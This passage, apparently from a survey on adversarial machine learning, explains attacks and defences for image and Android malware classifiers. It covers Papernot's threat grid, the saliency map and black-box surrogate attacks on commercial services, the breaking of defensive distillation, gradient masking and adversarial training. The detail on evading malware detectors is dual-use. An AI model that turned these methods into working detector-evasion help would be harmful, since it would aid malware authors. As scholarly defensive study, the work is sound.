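The grid's other axis describes the attacker's capabilities. Papernot and colleagues order its levels "loosely" from the strongest attacker to the weakest.

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| **Training data and network architecture** | The original training data, the training method and the complete trained network |
| **Network architecture** | The complete trained network, but not its training data |
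| **Training data** | A substitute dataset from the same distribution, but no knowledge of the network's design |
| **Oracle** | The ability to submit chosen inputs and observe the outputs, perhaps with a limit on their number |
| **Samples** | A collection of inputs with the network's outputs, but no ability to choose the inputs |

Two of the names are misleading. "Architecture" usually means the layout of a network's layers, but here it includes all the weights, so someone who had only read a published description of a network would not reach this level. "Training data" on its own means similar data rather than the data the network learned from.

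Papernot and colleagues compare the two weakest attackers to code-breakers. An attacker with an oracle is like a code-breaker who can have any message encrypted and study the result. An attacker with only samples is like one who has intercepted some messages and their encrypted versions. This attacker would probably need very many samples.

All five levels concern attacks on a trained network, so the grid leaves out poisoning. The table compares the grid with the two earlier frameworks.

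| | Huang and colleagues | Biggio, Fumera and Roli | Papernot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage of attack** | Training or use | Training or use | Use only |
| **Goal** | Type of violation and specificity | The same two, written as a quantity to maximise | One of four effects on the output |
| **Knowledge** | Algorithm, features and data, each to some degree | Training data, features, algorithm, trained parameters and feedback, each decided separately | Five levels in one rough order |
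| **Power to change data** | Insertion or alteration, within the limits of the application | Which samples, which features and by how much | A setting of the attack, outside the grid |
| **Classes** | Two | Two | Any number |
| **Tested on** | Spam and network traffic | Spam, biometric identification and network intrusion | Handwritten digits |

The grid separates evasion attackers whom the Berkeley taxonomy put in one class, but it gives less detail than either earlier framework about what the attacker can change.

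### Do the levels run from strong to weak?

Part of the order, from architecture down to oracle and then samples, holds by definition. An attacker with the complete network can calculate its output for any input, and so can do anything an attacker with an oracle can. An attacker with an oracle can collect input-output pairs, and so can match an attacker with samples if the query limit is high enough.

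The training data level does not fit into this sequence, because an attacker with substitute data can train a surrogate but cannot check whether a file will pass, while an attacker with an oracle can check files but may have no data to start from. Which attacker does better depends on the quality of the data and the number of queries. Šrndić and Laskov's weakest attacker did well against PDFrate with substitute data and no test queries, whereas Lowd and Meek's attacker needed a great many queries to beat a spam filter.

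Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, later gave up the single scale. They reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers by attackers who cannot see inside the model, and sorted them separately by whether the attacker can make queries, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. They regard the case without queries as the hardest, and give the example of a malware author who cannot test files on the victim's detector. This would rank access to an oracle above access to the training data, the reverse of the grid's order. Many real attackers would have both, since they can collect files and buy the antivirus product, but the grid has no level for that combination.

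The two strongest levels are also similar, because an evasion attacker who has the weights gains little from the original training data. The attack that Papernot and colleagues designed does not use that data.

The grid also treats the features as known. This is reasonable in image recognition, where the inputs are pixels, but Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, point out that security companies often keep features secret. A commercial malware detector may have a publicly known design but use private data from customers' machines, and may combine familiar features such as system calls with undisclosed ones such as a file's reputation. The paper's model therefore describes an attacker along four dimensions: knowledge of the features, knowledge of the algorithm, access to training examples, and the set of features the attacker can modify. An existing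 evasion attack worked less well when they restricted the attacker along these dimensions.

### The matrix of derivatives

Papernot and colleagues designed their attack for the architecture level. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they look for a small change to the input that produces a chosen output, but they measure its size by the number of features altered.

Suppose a network F takes M input features and gives N outputs, one for each class. The attack starts by calculating how each output responds to each input:

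∂Fⱼ(X)/∂xᵢ for every input i and every output j

Papernot and colleagues call this matrix the forward derivative, and mathematicians call it the Jacobian. For a digit with 784 pixels and ten classes, it has 7,840 entries. The attacker works through the network one layer at a time. If Hₖ is the list of outputs of layer k, Wₖ its weights, bₖ its constants and f′ the slope of its function, then

∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(Wₖ·Hₖ₋₁ + bₖ) × (Wₖ·∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

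The calculation runs from the first hidden layer to the output and uses every weight, so the attacker needs to know the weights as well as the layout of the network.

To illustrate the idea, Papernot and colleagues trained a very small network, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, to compute the logical function AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Fractional inputs count as the nearest whole number, so the correct output is 0 for both (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43).

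| Inputs | Correct answer | Network's output | Output rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.37) | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| (1, 0.43) | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

A change of 0.06 in one input moves the output by 0.84, so the average slope between the two points is 14. Near (1, 0) the slope is almost zero, and a small change there would barely affect the output. The attacker can therefore use the derivative to find which inputs are worth changing and which starting points are promising.

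The example is a slightly unfair test, because the network was trained only on the four cases with whole-number inputs. None of them showed that the output should switch from 0 to 1 at 0.5 rather than at about 0.4. But real networks also have to handle inputs that fall between their training examples, and an attacker can look for the ones they misclassify.

### The saliency map

With many classes, raising the output for the target class t is not enough, because the output for another class might rise faster. Papernot and colleagues combine both effects into one number for each feature:

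S(X, t)[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

A feature's value is 0 if increasing the feature would lower the target output or raise the sum of the others. The adversarial saliency map lists these values. A high value means that increasing the feature strongly raises the target output, strongly lowers the sum of the others, or both. A second version of the map reverses the signs to find features to decrease.

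The attack then runs in a loop:

1. Calculate the forward derivative for the current input.
2. Build the saliency map for the target class.
3. Change the feature with the highest value by a fixed amount θ.
4. Stop if the network now gives the target label or if the number of changed features has reached the limit. Otherwise start again.

In practice, very few single pixels met both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs. They give an invented example:

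| | Effect on target class | Effect on other classes | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | No, it raises the others slightly |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | No, it lowers the target slightly |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes |

The pair gets a value of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55, because each pixel offsets the other's small flaw. Larger groups might do better still, but the search would take much longer, since there are already about 307,000 pairs among 784 pixels.

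Papernot et al. also took the derivatives from the layer before the final probabilities, because the last step, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, produced extreme values that made the map less accurate. Biggio et al. had encountered a related problem when a network's squeezed output was too flat for gradient descent.

Papernot and colleagues call their approach much more powerful than earlier gradient methods. It gives the attacker useful extra information when there are ten classes, but most of this advantage disappears when there are only two. If the outputs are the probabilities of "malicious" and "benign", they add up to 1, so any feature that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The saliency value is then the square of the gradient for "benign", and it ranks the features in the same order as the gradient. Against a linear detector, the attack would add the features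 with the strongest benign weights first, as attackers of spam filters had done for years. The practice of changing a few features completely, instead of many features slightly, does carry over to malware.

### 270,000 altered digits

The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network based on LeNet, an early design for reading them. The network classified 99.4% of new digits correctly.

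Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 images of digits and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, for 270,000 attempts in all. Each step raised two pixels to full intensity, and an attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or about 112. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784. Each image took less than a second. The results were almost identical for images that the network had trained on and for new ones.

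The success rate is for the hardest goal in the grid, which is to have a given image classified under a chosen label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could pick the easiest of the nine, so the success rate for simple misclassification should be at least as high.

Whether the change is "small" depends on the measure. The saliency map attack changes about 32 pixels by up to 1 each, so its L0 is about 32, its L∞ is up to 1 and its L2 is up to about 5.7. The fast gradient sign method with an ε of 0.25 can change all 784 pixels, but its L∞ is only 0.25 and its L2 is up to 7.

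When the attack could only darken pixels, its success rate fell to 64.7% over 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any digit, including the target.

They also ran the attack on a blank image. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked recognisably like those digits, which suggests that the map finds features that matter for the class.

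### Which digits are hard to disguise

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were harder. It was easy to make an image pass as a 0, 8 or 9 but very hard to make one pass as a 1 or 7, perhaps because the attack could only add ink and those two digits have little of it.

To compare pairs of digits, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of turning source s into target t as

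H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε the average share of pixels changed to reach it. They estimated the integral by running the attack with nine budgets, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. Suppose one budget gives a success rate of 50% with an average change of 2%, and a larger one gives 100% with an average change of 4%. This stretch adds 0.5 × (2 + 4)/2 = 1.5 to the hardness. If the larger budget had needed an average change of 6%, it would add 2. The measure works only if the budgets are large enough for most attempts to succeed, because a pair for which every attempt failed would have a hardness of zero.

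Hardness can only be calculated after an attack, which is too late for a defender. Papernot and colleagues therefore proposed a quick estimate called adversarial distance. It is the share of features without a positive value in the first saliency map, so a value near 1 should mean that an input is hard to disguise. When adversarial distance was averaged over pairs of digits, its pattern was similar to that of hardness.

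The distance has a weakness as a guide to security, because it counts the useful features but ignores their strength. In the invented five-feature detector, the attacker can usefully add two of the five features, which gives a distance of 0.6. The distance would still be 0.6 if the help page had a weight of −20 and could hide almost anything on its own. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter had been easy to beat because it, too, had individually strong features.

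Papernot and colleagues also made a first attempt at defence by adding 18,000 adversarial samples to the training data and retraining the network. When they attacked the retrained network, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average change to the input grew by 37.5%, but most attacks still worked.

### What people saw

An altered image counts as adversarial only if people still see the original digit. Papernot and colleagues checked this with 349 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

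| Images | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit named |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | – | 71% |

Since about 97% of the attacks stayed below that threshold, most of the altered digits were still readable. Participants read altered digits as well as unaltered ones when the pixels changed by no more than 0.7 instead of the full 1, but with smaller changes the attack would have had to alter more pixels.

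Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the changes, but they did not ask participants whether an image looked altered. A digit with 32 bright specks can be readable and still look odd. A program could also detect the specks. In these experiments, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in adversarial samples than in ordinary ones, but Papernot and colleagues did not expect this check to work reliably elsewhere.

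### From digits to malware

Papernot and colleagues believed that changing fewer features would make attacks much easier in areas such as malware, where inputs are harder to alter than images. This reasoning has some merit, since each extra change makes it harder to keep a program working. Many malware features are also either present or absent, which suits an attack that switches a few features on completely rather than one that changes every feature slightly.

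But Papernot et al. tested the idea only on images of digits, which lack the main difficulties of altering real files. Any list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1 is a valid image, and the attacker can set each pixel without affecting the others. Real files are less flexible, as Šrndić and Laskov had found with PDFs, and a saliency map doesn't account for their constraints. It might give the highest rank to a feature that the attacker cannot add, or to one that cannot be changed without changing ten others.

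An altered digit also only has to remain readable to people, and it can lose a few pixels without harm, whereas altered malware has to keep working. The human study doesn't show whether it would.

The 4% figure does not apply to malware either. It means changing 32 pixels in a digit, but it would mean almost 22,000 changes to an Android app in the Drebin study, which used 545,000 possible features. The number of changes an attacker needs depends on how a detector spreads its weights over its features, which experiments on digits cannot show. Researchers soon adapted the saliency map attack to Android malware to find out.

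## Attacks without access to the model, and the first defences, 2016 to 2018

The saliency map attack uses every weight of the target network, which few real attackers would know. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers without knowing their weights, design or training method. They could only submit an image and see the label it received. Defences for deep networks appeared around the same time, but many only hid the gradient from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

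### Training a surrogate through queries

The PDF attack of 2013 had already used a surrogate, trained on files the attacker collected. In the new attack, the attacker collects very few inputs and generates the rest:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate network on the labelled images.
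4. Use the surrogate's derivatives to make one new image from each existing image, and add the new images to the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Make adversarial examples against the surrogate with a white-box method, and submit them to the target.

In step 4, the new image is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_y(x)/∂x)

where y is the label that the target gave to x, F_y is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The derivative shows in which directions the surrogate's output changes, and the attacker spends queries there because a changing output takes more labels to copy. The choice of images matters a good deal. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

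The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. A variant adds only 400 images per round after the third, which reduces the total to 100 × 2³ + 400 × 3 = 2,000.

### Tests on commercial services

MetaMind, Amazon and Google offered to train a classifier on a customer's data and host it. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to each service and attacked the resulting classifiers using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3.

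MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples when the attack started from 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72% when it started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The paper reports that the hand-drawn set grew to 6,400 images, which takes six doublings. Six doublings would turn the 150 test images into 9,600.

They tried both a deep network and a logistic regression model as the surrogate when attacking Amazon and Google. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified.

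| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (cheaper version) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier was also a logistic regression, which probably explains why a logistic regression surrogate did so well after only 800 queries.

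The attack could work with surrogates that were much less accurate than the target. The two used against MetaMind classified 81% and 67% of new digits correctly, compared with 95% for the target. In a separate test on traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy.

These success rates somewhat overstate how well the attack worked, because they include digits that the services would have got wrong anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. The changes to the images were also large. Against a network the researchers had trained themselves, 85% of the examples transferred with an ε of 0.5 but only 22% with an ε of 0.25. In one test, the rates for nine surrogate designs ranged from 43% to 76%, and the best was a copy of the target's design, although Papernot and colleagues say that the surrogate's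 design has a limited effect.

### Transfer between different kinds of classifier

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how well adversarial examples transfer between models that work in different ways. They trained five classifiers on the same digits: a deep network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. A sixth classifier combined their predictions by vote.

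Examples made against the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. Voting helped only partly, since up to 44.14% of the examples still fooled the combination. The deep network was much harder to fool, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source of the examples. The comparison is a little uneven, because the attack on the decision tree changed the images only about a tenth as much as the other attacks did, so its examples were less likely to transfer.

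Papernot and colleagues' figures show that transfer between techniques was strong against the simpler classifiers but weak against the deep network, although they call it a strong phenomenon. The attack on MetaMind's deep network may have done better because its surrogate was trained on the target's outputs and because it made slightly larger changes (an ε of 0.3 instead of 0.25).

*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, says that the fundamental reasons why adversarial examples transfer are not well understood, and that transfer does not always occur. Another survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), reports a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that the weakness comes from the data. On this view, the data contain patterns that help to predict the label but that small changes can easily disturb, and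 models of different designs learn the same patterns.

The cyber security survey also notes that adversarial examples made for one model often cause errors in another, but rarely produce the specific wrong label the attacker chose. This limitation does not help a malware detector, because the only wrong label for a malicious file is "benign".

### Secrecy as a defence

An attacker who sees only a model's labels can still evade it, even if the company keeps the model, training data and learning method secret. Lowd and Meek had shown this for linear filters in 2005, but their attacker often needed hundreds of thousands of queries to disguise one message. An attacker can train a surrogate model with a few thousand queries and then use it on any number of inputs.

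The model's owner could try to spot suspicious queries, but Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can spread them over many accounts. The researchers expect larger inputs and more complex models to raise the number of queries needed.

The experiments provide less evidence about secrecy in malware detection, where the attacker may not know the features and has to build a file for each query.

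Copying a model also harms its owner directly if the model is a trade secret. The grid of goals and capabilities in the saliency map paper left out this harm because it covered only errors in a trained network's output. Papernot and other colleagues set out a wider threat model in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016). It follows data through the whole system to identify where an attacker could interfere. In a malware detector, that could be when the system collects a file, extracts its features or scores them with the model, or when another program acts on the verdict. The attacker's goals come from general computer security: confidentiality (learning about the model or its data), integrity (controlling its outputs) and availability (making it unusable). The threat model therefore covers the poisoning and privacy attacks in the Berkeley taxonomy, which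 the grid had omitted.

### Defensive distillation

The same group proposed one of the most promising early defences in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). They adapted a method for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one.

The last step of a deep classifier, called the softmax, turns one raw score per class into probabilities. The raw scores are called logits. If zᵢ is the logit for class i, the probability is

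Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A temperature of 20 gives 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%, so a high temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Replace each training label with the network's probabilities. A badly written 7 might become "60% a 7, 40% a 1".
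3. Train a second network of the same design on the new labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The argument for the defence starts from the derivative of each output with respect to input j:

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

If the logits stay the same, a higher T makes the derivatives smaller, and gradient attacks depend on those derivatives. Papernot and colleagues expected training to encode this low sensitivity in the second network's weights, where it would remain when T returned to 1. They described this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

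In the first tests of distillation, the saliency map attack made 900 attempts against each network and could change at most 112 features. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 points, and some gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

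### How distillation failed

The black-box paper contains a first sign that distillation could be evaded. Papernot and colleagues attacked distilled networks directly with the fast gradient sign method, and the attack failed. When they trained an ordinary surrogate and attacked that instead, the resulting examples fooled the distilled networks at every temperature tested. Distillation had removed the gradient that led to the adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. The paper calls defences of this kind gradient masking.

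Carlini and Wagner then explained why the gradient had vanished. The argument for distillation depended on the logits staying the same, but training a network at a temperature of 100 can make its logits about 100 times as large, which offsets the temperature. In a distilled network they measured, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary one.

Suppose that ordinary training of a two-class network produces logits 5 apart. The probability of the preferred class, p, is then 99.3%, and the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), or about 0.007. Training at a temperature of 100 might produce logits 500 apart. When the temperature is set back to 1, the factor is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The flat outputs that stopped the gradient attack on PDF detectors in 2013 had the same cause.

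Carlini and Wagner's own attack avoids the problem by working with the logits. It looks for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and t is the label the attacker wants. If the target class has a logit of 4 and the strongest other class has 10, f is 6. The attack succeeds once f is 0 or less. With κ at 0, there is no benefit in continuing past that point, while a larger κ favours a more confident error. The constant c balances success against the size of the change, and the attack tries many values of c to find a small one that works.

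Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. The worst, the standard training loss that most earlier attacks had used, needed changes about three times as large as the best.

They built versions of the attack for L0, L2 and L∞, and all three succeeded every time on both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average size of the change when the target label was chosen at random. The saliency map attack has two figures because it can use either the logits or the final probabilities.

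| Attack | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, L0 | 56 or 45 | fails | 58 or 110 | fails |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. On photographs it nearly doubled the L2 and L∞ distances, but the changes were very small. Raising the temperature had steadily reduced the success of the saliency map attack, but it had no visible effect on the L2 distance for digits.

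On ordinary digits, the saliency map attack needed about three times as many changes as the new L0 attack. The saliency map attack chooses pixels to change two at a time and never reconsiders them. The L0 attack starts with every pixel open to change, then repeatedly rules out the one that contributes least, until it can no longer find an adversarial example. On large photographs, the saliency map attack could not run because each step would have had to compare about 2³⁶ pairs of values.

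The original test of distillation was also weaker than it needed to be. According to Carlini and Wagner, who checked with them, Papernot and colleagues used an attack based on derivatives of the final probabilities, although their saliency map paper had already found the logits more accurate. The logit version of the attack also fails against distillation, but for a different reason. It gives a change in a very unlikely class the same weight as a change in a leading one, and distillation magnifies this flaw.

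Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation by transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network. Examples made with κ = 20 almost always fooled a second ordinary network, and κ = 40 was enough to fool a distilled one. They recommend testing any new defence this way, since transfer works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Researchers continued to propose defences that failed in much the same way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed attacks that defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits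 that the defenders had set.

One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it gives no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its output, but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. The designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the new attack reduced it to 0%. They had reported 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

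Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient calculated for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. Attackers could overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. The defence's designers had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is masking gradients:

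- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

The designers of thermometer encoding had published results that showed the second sign, but they did not recognise it. Examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Their white-box attack must have been weak, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can.

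Athalye and colleagues conclude from this that every defence must be tested against an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and obeys only the limits in the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt again. Athalye and colleagues also think that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's design and training algorithm and submit queries.

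A defence that survives such an attack may still fail against a better one. The defender has to show that no permitted attack can succeed, so a single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness.

### Training against the worst case

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had written its aim as a single formula:

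min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, E is the average over inputs x with correct labels y, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change to each input that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimum, the defender finds the weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

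In the invented five-feature detector, S might allow the attacker to add a help page, a language menu or both. The malicious app would score 6 unchanged, 4 with the help page, 4.5 with the language menu and 2.5 with both. Training would use the version with the lowest score, 2.5, and adjust the weights until the detector flagged that version too, if this were possible without flagging too many harmless apps.

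For a deep network, nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the return to the nearest allowed point. To see how good the approximation was, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at different points but with very similar losses. This suggests that gradient methods will rarely find anything much worse, though it does not rule out a rare exception.

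When the allowed changes were large, networks trained on single-step attacks learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Network size also mattered, because very small networks trained against this stronger attack gave every image the same label.

The best digit network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack with an ε of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.8% under attack, when each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With ordinary training, the same design scored 95.2% on unaltered photographs, so the defence lowered that accuracy by about eight points and still failed on more than half of the attacked images. The CIFAR-10 result held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it a year later. They measured 47% accuracy under attack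 and found no sign of masked gradients.

A small worst-case loss, which Mądry and colleagues describe as a guarantee, guarantees robustness only against changes in the set S, and only if the search finds the worst case. Athalye and colleagues note that training on L∞ attacks gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

For malware, S would have to contain only changes that leave the program working. Limiting the distance between two feature lists does not ensure that.

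## From images to malware: attacks on Android, PDF and Windows detectors, 2016 to 2018

Most malware features are either present or absent, so an attack has to change a few of them completely instead of changing all of them slightly. The altered program does not have to look unchanged to a person, so its author can make large, obvious changes. But it must still run and do its harm, which is difficult because a single wrong byte can stop it from running.

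### The saliency map attack on Android apps

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted the saliency map attack to Android malware. They knew of no public neural network that detected malware from static features, so they trained their own on the data Arp and colleagues had collected for Drebin. The data covers 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, with 545,333 yes/no features. More than half of the features are network addresses, most of them found in only one app. The average malicious app has 62 features.

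Grosse and colleagues trained 36 networks, varying the number and size of the layers and the share of malware in each training batch. The networks missed between 4.6% and 17.5% of the malware and flagged between 0.3% and 6.9% of the benign apps. Their accuracy was at least 93%, but this is uninformative because a detector that called every app benign would score 95.7% on this data. The networks were slightly worse than Drebin, which missed about 6% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The networks with false positive rates between 1.2% and 1.5% missed about 9%. Grosse and colleagues nevertheless consider their networks comparable to the best detectors of the time.

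The attacker knows the whole network and works as follows:

1. Calculate how fast the output for "benign" rises as each feature increases.
2. Among the features that the app lacks and the attacker may add, add the one with the largest effect.
3. Stop if the network now labels the app benign, if the attacker has added 20 features, or if no remaining feature would help. Otherwise start again.

With only two classes, this ranks the features in the same order as the full saliency map.

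The attacker can only add features, because removing them could break the app. The additions must come from the manifest, where a new entry takes one line and doesn't change the code. That leaves about 234,000 features to choose from. Grosse and colleagues set the limit of 20 additions so that an app of average size would not have an unusual number of features. The middle half of the malicious apps have between 35 and 83 features.

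The gradient is less reliable here than for images, because it describes the effect of a very small change and the attacker can only change a feature from 0 to 1. Suppose a unit in the network computes max(0, 4x − 3) for some feature x, and its output pushes the verdict towards benign. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the attack would skip the feature, although adding it would raise the unit's output from 0 to 1. An attack that tried each addition might therefore do better than this one.

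Even so, the attack let 35% to 84% of previously detected malware get past, depending on the network. The table shows some of the networks.

| Units in each hidden layer | Malware in training batches | Malware missed, no attack | Benign apps flagged | Evasion | Features added (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200 | 30% | 9.7% | 1.3% | 63% | 14.5 |
| 200, 200 | 50% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 69% | 13.5 |
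| 200 | 40% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 82% | 11.5 |
| 10, 10 | 40% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 56% | 16.1 |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 84% | 11.5 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 35% | 17.8 |

The evasion rate excludes malware that the network already missed before the attack. If those apps were included, the share of malware missed under attack would be about two thirds for the network in the first row.

Grosse and colleagues found no clear link between a network's design and its resistance to evasion. The two networks with ten units per layer differ only in their training mix, yet their evasion rates are 28 points apart. With one result per network, it is hard to tell whether such differences would recur if the networks were retrained.

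The 20 features the attacker needed to add are a substantial change to an average malicious app, which has 62. They are under 0.004% of the 545,333 possible features, far below the 4% of pixels changed on average in the experiment on digits, but nearly all of those possible features are absent from any one app.

### The 2017 version, and whether the apps worked

The conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), gives a headline evasion rate of 63%, compared with up to 85% in the 2016 paper. The figure is lower because the later paper reports only the networks with two layers of 200 units, trained on 30%, 40% or 50% malware. Evasion of these networks ranged from 63% to 69% in both papers.

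The networks' weakness was also narrow. Across all the altered apps, the attack used only 89 different features, most often permissions. Against two of the three networks, it added the same permission to more than 80% of the malicious apps. A defender who knew this could look for these features, though the attacker might then find others that work.

According to the 2017 abstract, the technique guarantees that the malware keeps its functions. The argument is that one extra line in the manifest does not change the code. This is plausible, but neither version reports that anyone built or ran an altered app. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, note that the attack never generates malicious files and assumes that some file exists for every list of features. The evasion rates were therefore measured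 on feature lists, as in the PDF experiments of 2013.

### Defences for the Android networks

Grosse and colleagues tried several defences on the design with two layers of 200 units. The first was to cut the number of features, to leave the attacker fewer to add. This usually made evasion easier. When a network used only manifest features, the evasion rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%, probably because the attacker could now add any feature the network used. Keeping only the features most informative about the label did not help either. With up to 1,600 of them, at least 70% of the attacks succeeded. With 1,700, the rate fell to about 60%, roughly the same as with all the features.

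Grosse and colleagues explain that each feature influences the verdict more when there are fewer features, so each addition helps the attacker more.

Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, lowered the evasion rate from 64% to 38.5% in the best case. It had seemed to work much better on images, where it cut the attack's success rate to about 5% or less. The distilled networks also missed considerably more unaltered malware, and one flagged 6.4% of benign apps instead of 4%. Part of the drop in evasion may have been due to gradient masking, because the attack followed the distilled network's own gradient. Grosse and colleagues did not try examples made against an ordinary network, one of the methods Carlini and Wagner used to break distillation on images.

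For retraining, they added 20, 100 or 250 adversarial apps to the training data and trained for one more round. They conclude that this made most networks more resistant, but the gains were small and unreliable:

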